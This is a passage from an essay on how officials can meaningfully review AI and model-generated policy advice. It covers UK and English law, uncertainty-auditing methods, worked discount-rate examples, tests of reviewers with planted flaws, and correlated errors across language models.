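Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put the idea into statute by defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated assessment of a person's characteristics. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations saying that particular kinds of case do or don't qualify. The Act also made the classification less important, because organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell people, let them contest the result and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records.

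The UK and EU data protection rules cover decisions about a particular person. Suppose a model recommends ending a housing benefit for everyone under 25, and a minister approves without reading the analysis. If a computer program later stops one woman's payments, she may be able to demand that a person look at her case. That person can check her age, but the rules give her no right to have anyone reconsider the age limit, which the model chose. The rules are even less likely to apply to the choice of a buffer distance around data centres, because that choice needn't involve anyone's personal data.

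An older line of English public law does cover general policy. In 2002 the British government banned kava-kava, a herbal remedy linked to liver damage. The National Association of Health Stores challenged the ban, arguing that officials had not properly informed the minister of a leading expert's views. The government replied that the law should treat a minister as knowing whatever her officials know. In 2005 the Court of Appeal rejected that argument. It held that a minister may rely on a summary, but must personally know any fact so relevant that ignoring it would make the decision unlawful. The court upheld the ban because the missing information did not meet that test.

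If officials' knowledge doesn't count as the minister's, information in a model's training data presumably doesn't either. But the law requires a minister to consider only a few facts, and she can know all of them and still approve a recommendation without thinking. A court would also usually assume that she had read everything in her briefing.

### A council and an unread draft

Suppose a council like Kingsland's passes a water ordinance without reading it. A chatbot wrote it for the city manager, and nobody has asked the city's water engineer, who knows that the ordinance's $25 annual fee should be a one-time charge. Neither rule would bind a council in Georgia, because the US Telecom rule governs federal agencies and the Health Stores rule is English. US courts also seldom ask whether legislators read what they passed. Applying both rules to this case still shows how much of the problem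 each would catch.

Under the US Telecom rule, a court could call the vote a rubber stamp if it accepted that the chatbot was an outsider and if there was proof, such as a recording of members admitting they hadn't read the text. Or it might find that the advice came from the council's own manager and end its inquiry there. If members had asked two questions and cut the fee to $20, their vote would probably not count as a rubber stamp, even if they had no idea why the fee existed.

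Under the Health Stores rule, the council members would have to know about the engineer's objection if it was important enough, and an employee's knowledge of it wouldn't suffice. If the engineer's note was in the papers for the meeting, though, the court would probably assume that the members had seen it. The test doesn't depend on who wrote the ordinance, so the result would be the same if the use of AI stayed hidden. The council could also pass the test without examining a value judgement, such as charging every household the same fee regardless of income, unless some law required the council to consider it.

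Both tests depend on what was in the members' minds, which is hard to prove. Proving whether the council held a public hearing is much easier, and where the law requires one, failing to hold it can be enough to overturn an ordinance. At a hearing, the engineer or a resident could have told the members about the fee before they voted, but the members could also have passed the draft unchanged without seriously considering what they heard.

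## What would make review substantive

A court examining an approval after the fact has to guess what the official was thinking. The people who organise a review can do better, because they decide in advance what the reviewer sees and when. Analysts devised several ways of doing this for energy and climate models long before officials had chatbots.

### Auditing a model and its purpose

A sensitivity analysis doesn't show who chose the inputs, or whether the model answers the reviewer's question at all. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, proposed a broader check that they called sensitivity auditing. (The title comes from an Italian novel in which a priest uses Latin to confuse a parishioner.) It has seven rules, which in plain words are:

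1. Watch for mathematics that impresses people without informing them.
2. Hunt for assumptions, including those the modellers have forgotten.
3. Look for uncertainty that somebody has shrunk or inflated to suit an argument.
4. Find the assumptions that move the result before a critic does.
5. Let outsiders see and understand the model.
6. Check that the model answers the right question.
7. Vary all the uncertain inputs together.

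*Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) describes an audit of a 2016 plan for feeding the world in 2050. The planners had estimated that the world could farm 438 million fewer hectares. The auditors pointed out that estimates of the land in use today are uncertain by about 20%, so nobody could know the 2050 figure to three digits. The planners had also assumed that crop yields would keep rising at a constant rate, although soils erode and wear out, and hadn't tested how much this assumption mattered. Under the sixth rule, the auditors objected that the plan treated poor countries' weak position in the food trade as a technical problem.

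An official who read this audit would know not to rely on the 438 million, but she wouldn't have a better figure. Saltelli and colleagues also admit that auditors, like modellers, can ask the wrong question, and they want affected citizens to take part in the audit. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) adds that not every rule suits every model. The rules can also make auditors too suspicious. A comment titled *whether environmental modellers are wrong* replies that modellers who test only some of their uncertainties may lack computing power, staff or time.

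### Grading the numbers

In 1990, Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz set out NUSAP, a scheme for grading numbers. It is named after the five things it records about a number: numeral, unit, spread (the likely error), assessment (how reliable experts think the number is) and pedigree (a set of scores for how people arrived at it). One of the pedigree scores rates the evidence, from 0 for crude speculation to 4 for a large sample of direct measurements.

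In the early 2000s the Dutch public health institute, RIVM, calculated that overhead power lines add 0.4 to 0.5 cases of childhood leukaemia a year to a national total of about 110. According to Saltelli and colleagues, later analysts found 35 assumptions behind this figure and ranked them with the help of RIVM's own experts. The assumption that power lines cause leukaemia at all ranked first. Studies had found only an association, and the ministry had asked RIVM to treat it as causal. The assumptions that most influenced the result also had the weakest support. The most doubtful ones came with numbers RIVM had borrowed from other fields, so nobody would have found them by checking RIVM's own calculations.

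Van der Sluijs, Risbey and colleagues (2002), in *Uncertainty management in complex models*, tried NUSAP on TIMER, an energy model with about 300 inputs that formed part of IMAGE.

1. They varied the inputs between half and one and a half times their usual values. About a third of the inputs had a noticeable effect on carbon dioxide emissions.
2. They picked 39 parameters that were influential or doubtful, and invited 19 experts to a two-day workshop.
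3. The experts discussed the parameters in three groups. Each expert then scored every parameter's pedigree and how far it depended on people's values or politics.
4. The researchers plotted each parameter's influence on emissions against the strength of its pedigree.

A parameter's weak pedigree matters little if the parameter hardly affects the result. Three parameters came close to having both a weak pedigree and a strong influence: the economy's shift between industries, population growth, and the rate at which energy efficiency improves without any policy. A minister could realistically ask about these three, but not about 300 parameters.

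The scores were rough. On a scale from 0 to 1, most parameters had an average strength between 0.3 and 0.6, so the pedigrees didn't distinguish well between them. Experts also agreed more within their groups than across them, which suggests that discussion had brought their scores closer together. And the scheme grades only the numbers in a model, so it can't account for a technology the modellers left out.

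### Rival worldviews

When the evidence fits several answers, modellers can run the same model once for each coherent set of beliefs. Van Asselt and Rotmans (1996), in *Uncertainty in perspective*, used three worldviews from a theory by the anthropologist Michael Thompson and his colleagues. Individualists consider nature robust and prefer to adapt to change. Egalitarians consider it fragile and prefer prevention. Hierarchists think it can tolerate disturbance within limits and want institutions to enforce those limits. The modeller translates each worldview into parameters and a policy, then compares the runs.

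In *Global Modelling*, Janssen and de Vries did this with a simple model of the economy and climate. The table shows what happens when each group is right about how the world works.

| Worldview | Economic growth per year | Carbon dioxide emissions | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualist | Above 2% | Over 40 billion tonnes of carbon a year by 2100 | 0.5°C |
| Hierarchist | 1.5% | Rise at first, then fall as fossil fuels are phased out | Levels off |
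| Egalitarian | About 1% | Fall early in the century | Over 1°C |

The individualists emit the most and get the least warming, because their run assumes a climate that barely responds to carbon dioxide. A reviewer who sees only that run might think a relaxed policy is safe. With all three runs, she can ask what would happen if the individualists chose the policy and the egalitarians were right about the climate.

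The method's weakness is that it packages facts with values. Somebody may care a great deal about equality and still think the climate is fairly robust, but none of the three runs combines those views. The climate's sensitivity doesn't depend on anyone's politics, so it would be better to let the reviewer choose the values and show her the range of evidence on the facts.

Running the worldviews also took a lot of work. In *Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Modelling*, Van Asselt, Rotmans and colleagues reported that delays had reduced their climate case to a feasibility study, with verbal descriptions instead of results. Dahinden, Querol and colleagues (2000), in *Exploring the use of computer models in participatory integrated assessment*, later drew on 52 discussion groups with members of the public in Europe and the United States. In 18 of these groups, a trained moderator operated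 TARGETS, the model Van Asselt, Rotmans and colleagues had been building. Across the project, the models helped people grasp the scale and uncertainty of climate change, but most participants found them less helpful for exploring what to do about it.

### Mapping the pathways

*Cartography of pathways* (Edenhofer and Kowarsch, 2015) sets out the method behind Ottmar Edenhofer's comparison of scientists to mapmakers. It takes five steps from the philosopher John Dewey: notice a problem, analyse it and state the aims, propose means, judge both the means and the aims by what the means would lead to, and check again once the policy is in force.

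The fourth step is the unusual one. Suppose a government wants to keep warming below two degrees at the lowest cost, and its analysts propose a carbon tax and subsidies for renewable energy. They then find that the cheapest plan needs a lot of bioenergy. Growing the fuel could raise food prices, and clearing land for it could release more greenhouse gases. The government should then add food security to its aims, look for other means, and perhaps reconsider the two-degree goal itself. An adviser who treats the goal as fixed would never reopen it for discussion.

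Edenhofer and Kowarsch say that the IPCC's mitigation group used the approach to some extent. They acknowledge that mapping so many consequences is hard work. For climate policy, the fifth step may also come decades after the people who chose the pathway have left office.

### What a reviewer of AI advice needs

A reviewer can control what goes into the request to a language model, what the memo must contain and what happens to the memo afterwards, even though nobody can score the model's inputs one by one, as the experts did with TIMER. The older methods and the experiments on reviewers suggest seven conditions for substantive review, though nobody seems to have tested them together.

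The reviewer should set the value choices before the adviser starts work. These include the discount rate, whose losses count and how much risk is acceptable. There is decent evidence that this is practical. Governments set their own target in the acid rain talks that used the RAINS model, and language models generally followed an interest rate when researchers stated one. The reviewer could ask the adviser to list choices she hasn't thought of, although it may leave some out.

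She should also see what would reverse the recommendation. Readers of the IIASA study couldn't tell how easily its nuclear result would change. Research also suggests that people use explanations well when those explanations make checking easier. No one has tested whether officials make better decisions when a memo states what would reverse its recommendation.

A reviewer who records her view before reading the AI's advice has something to compare it with. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other designs meant to make people think, with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Taken together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them less. The effect on policy decisions is unknown, and people in other experiments often gave up their first answer once they heard the advice.

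The reviewer needs a separate alternative from a second adviser, because she can't choose an option that nobody has shown her. The second adviser should start from the original question, since one who starts from the first adviser's draft will probably repeat its omissions.

Time and skill are harder to specify. The more skilled West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, but AI training didn't protect the doctors in Pakistan from planted errors. Knowledge of the subject may therefore help more than a course on AI. For a water ordinance, a reviewer could get some of that knowledge by talking with the water superintendent for ten minutes.

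Rejecting a recommendation shouldn't take the reviewer more effort than approving it. Since extra effort discourages people from correcting an AI, a form that requires a page of reasons for rejection should also require a page for approval. She also needs a tolerable alternative to the model's draft, or she may have to accept a bad one even after reading it carefully.

Finally, she should give her reasons in her own words. Holding people accountable for their accuracy seems to reduce automation bias, but no one has tested whether writing one's own reasons for a policy helps. A chatbot can also write the reasons for her. It would be harder to fake a short conversation in which a colleague asks why she chose this option and what would change her mind.

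### A flood barrier in two memos

Suppose a city can build a flood barrier for $100 million now, and the barrier would prevent $400 million of damage in 50 years. Preventing that damage is worth about $149 million today at a discount rate of 2% (400 / 1.02⁵⁰) and about $91 million at 3%. The barrier is worth its cost only if the discount rate is below about 2.8%.

An adviser that uses 3% by default might write:

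> The barrier would cost $100 million, and its benefits have a present value of $91 million. Since the costs exceed the benefits, we recommend against building it.

Nothing in this memo is false. The council could check the arithmetic, find it correct and never learn that it had a choice. A better memo would be only slightly longer:

> The barrier would cost $100 million now and prevent about $400 million of damage in 50 years. At a discount rate of 2%, that benefit is worth $149 million today, so the barrier is worth building. At 3%, the benefit is worth $91 million, which is less than the barrier costs. The break-even rate is about 2.8%, and the council should choose which rate to use. The damage estimate comes from a single study and could be anywhere from $250 million to $600 million. We have not estimated the cost of buying out the houses most at risk.

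Most council members have no opinion on whether a 2.8% discount rate is too high. But choosing a rate means deciding how much to spend now to spare someone a dollar of damage in 50 years. The most they would spend is 37 cents at 2%, 25 cents at 2.8%, and 23 cents at 3%.

The damage estimate needs attention too. The table shows what preventing the damage is worth today.

| Damage prevented in 50 years | Discount rate 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
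|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 million | $152 million | $93 million | $57 million | $22 million |
| $400 million | $243 million | $149 million | $91 million | $35 million |
| $600 million | $365 million | $223 million | $137 million | $52 million |

If the council chooses a rate of 1%, the barrier is worth building even on the lowest estimate, while at 5% it is not worth building even on the highest. A better flood study would change the decision only at rates in between, so the council should settle the rate before it pays for a study.

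Even the better memo shares a hidden assumption with the other, that the flood comes in exactly 50 years. If it came in 25, preventing it would be worth $191 million at a 3% discount rate, and the barrier would pass. A council member who asked "what if it comes sooner?" would have found this without knowing any economics.

### Testing the review with planted flaws

An office can test its reviewers by giving them flawed recommendations and counting how many they catch. This repeats the experiment of secretly swapping the memo until there are enough results to count. Airports already do something similar with baggage screeners, whose software adds images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. For policy advice, a test could work like this:

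1. Take real recommendations and give each one a flaw that matters to the reviewer, such as a zone that doesn't exist, a discount rate she has ruled out or a missing cheap option. Leave the evidence that exposes it in the file.
2. Mix them with sound recommendations, so that nobody can pass by rejecting everything.
3. Tell reviewers that tests take place, but not when. Someone outside the office keeps the list and stops any planted flaw before it takes effect.
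4. Count the flaws caught and the sound recommendations wrongly rejected, with a separate count for each kind of flaw.

Suppose the reviewers catch none of 20 flaws. That doesn't prove that they never catch any. If they really caught 14%, they would still miss all 20 about one time in twenty, because 0.86²⁰ is roughly 0.05. With any higher catch rate, 20 misses in a row would be less likely than that. The upper 95% limit on the catch rate is therefore

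1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

and the office can be fairly confident that at least 86% of such flaws get through. A middling result is less informative. If the reviewers catch ten of 20, the 95% range for the true rate runs from about 27% to 73%.

Tests with planted flaws can overstate how well reviewers catch real ones, because rare things are harder to spot. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search for tools in cluttered images. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. An office that plants flaws in half of its test memos may therefore learn little about reviewers who see one real flaw a month. It also can't put a fake ordinance before a public meeting, so it would have to test staff reviews or use old cases.

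Even so, this test would be far more informative than an override rate. Suppose two offices each receive 100 recommendations, ten of them flawed. One office rejects the ten flawed ones, while the other rejects ten good ones and approves all the flawed ones. Both have an override rate of 10%. Setting a target for the rate would make it even less useful, because reviewers could meet the target by rejecting things that don't matter.

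### When two advisers make the same mistake

The easiest way to get an alternative is to ask another AI. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If two models each picked at random among three wrong answers, they would match a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

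Suppose two advisers each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and the reviewer looks closely only when they disagree. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on one question out of 100, and the second adviser exposes nine of the first one's ten errors. If the second is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, it exposes only five. The reviewer might even feel safer in the second situation, because the advisers disagree on 10 questions instead of 18.

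A reviewer can make a second opinion more independent by giving the advisers different documents, or by asking someone who knows the place in question. An office can also test for shared errors by putting a false figure in a background paper. If both advisers repeat it, their agreement on such figures shows only that they read the same paper.

### Cost, delay and reviews for show

Checks like these cost money. Ha-Duong (2001), in *Transparency and control in engineering integrated assessment models*, estimated that reusable software costs about ten times as much as a program written to run once. The TIMER exercise produced a 227-page report. Language models make some of this work much faster, since they can rewrite a memo for another discount rate in a minute. But the reviewer's attention is still limited, and reading many alternative memos uses it up quickly.

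Delay can do more harm than the extra cost. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* describes a recent revision of the US air quality standard for fine particles that took three years to change one number. Officials had to process 700,000 comments and published a 200-page explanation. If a standard is too weak, people keep breathing the pollution it allows while the government reviews it.

Each check has to be worth its cost, including the cost of waiting for it. If a check costs $50,000 and has a 5% chance of stopping a $10 million mistake, it saves $500,000 on average. If the worst possible mistake would cost $100,000, the same check saves at most $5,000 on average, and the office should skip it.

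The objection that reviews can be staged is more serious, because an office could meet all seven conditions on paper. The reviewer could write "no strong view" before opening the memo, then have a chatbot produce both the alternative and her reasons. Luo and colleagues similarly argue that public participation is substantive when people help design a simulation, and that asking a community to comment on a finished one meets only the formal requirement.

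A review can also look stronger than it is when nobody intends to mislead. Ha-Duong noted that journals usually didn't ask referees to verify a model's results or inspect its code, but an official who hears that a model is "peer reviewed" might well assume the referees had done so. A test of whether reviewers catch planted flaws is harder to fake than a completed form, provided that someone outside the office chooses the flaws, because an office that sets its own test can make them easy to find.

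### How much review each decision needs

Few decisions justify every check. The effort spent on review should depend on how much harm a mistake could do and how hard it would be to undo. The table gives one possible scheme, which nobody has tested.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm | Follow the adviser under an open authorisation and check a random sample | Set the value choices and ask someone with local knowledge |
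| Serious harm | Set the value choices, show what would reverse the advice, get an alternative and fix an expiry date | Meet all seven conditions, have outsiders audit the advice and test the reviewers with planted flaws |

The backflow fee in Kingsland belongs in the top left, because the city could refund $25 and a sample would probably have found the error soon enough. The data centre ordinance is harder to place. The council was able to rescind it, but couldn't have moved a data centre already built under it. Reversibility therefore depends on what people do relying on a decision, as well as whether the council can vote again.

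Someone other than the advising model should sort decisions by risk, since a model that misses a danger in its advice may also rate the decision as harmless. Small decisions also need sorting as a group. If a city uses one chatbot for 500 minor permits a year, one bad assumption could affect all of them. The city can test the chatbot once on that kind of permit and rely on the result for many cases, but it has to repeat the test when the vendor changes the model.
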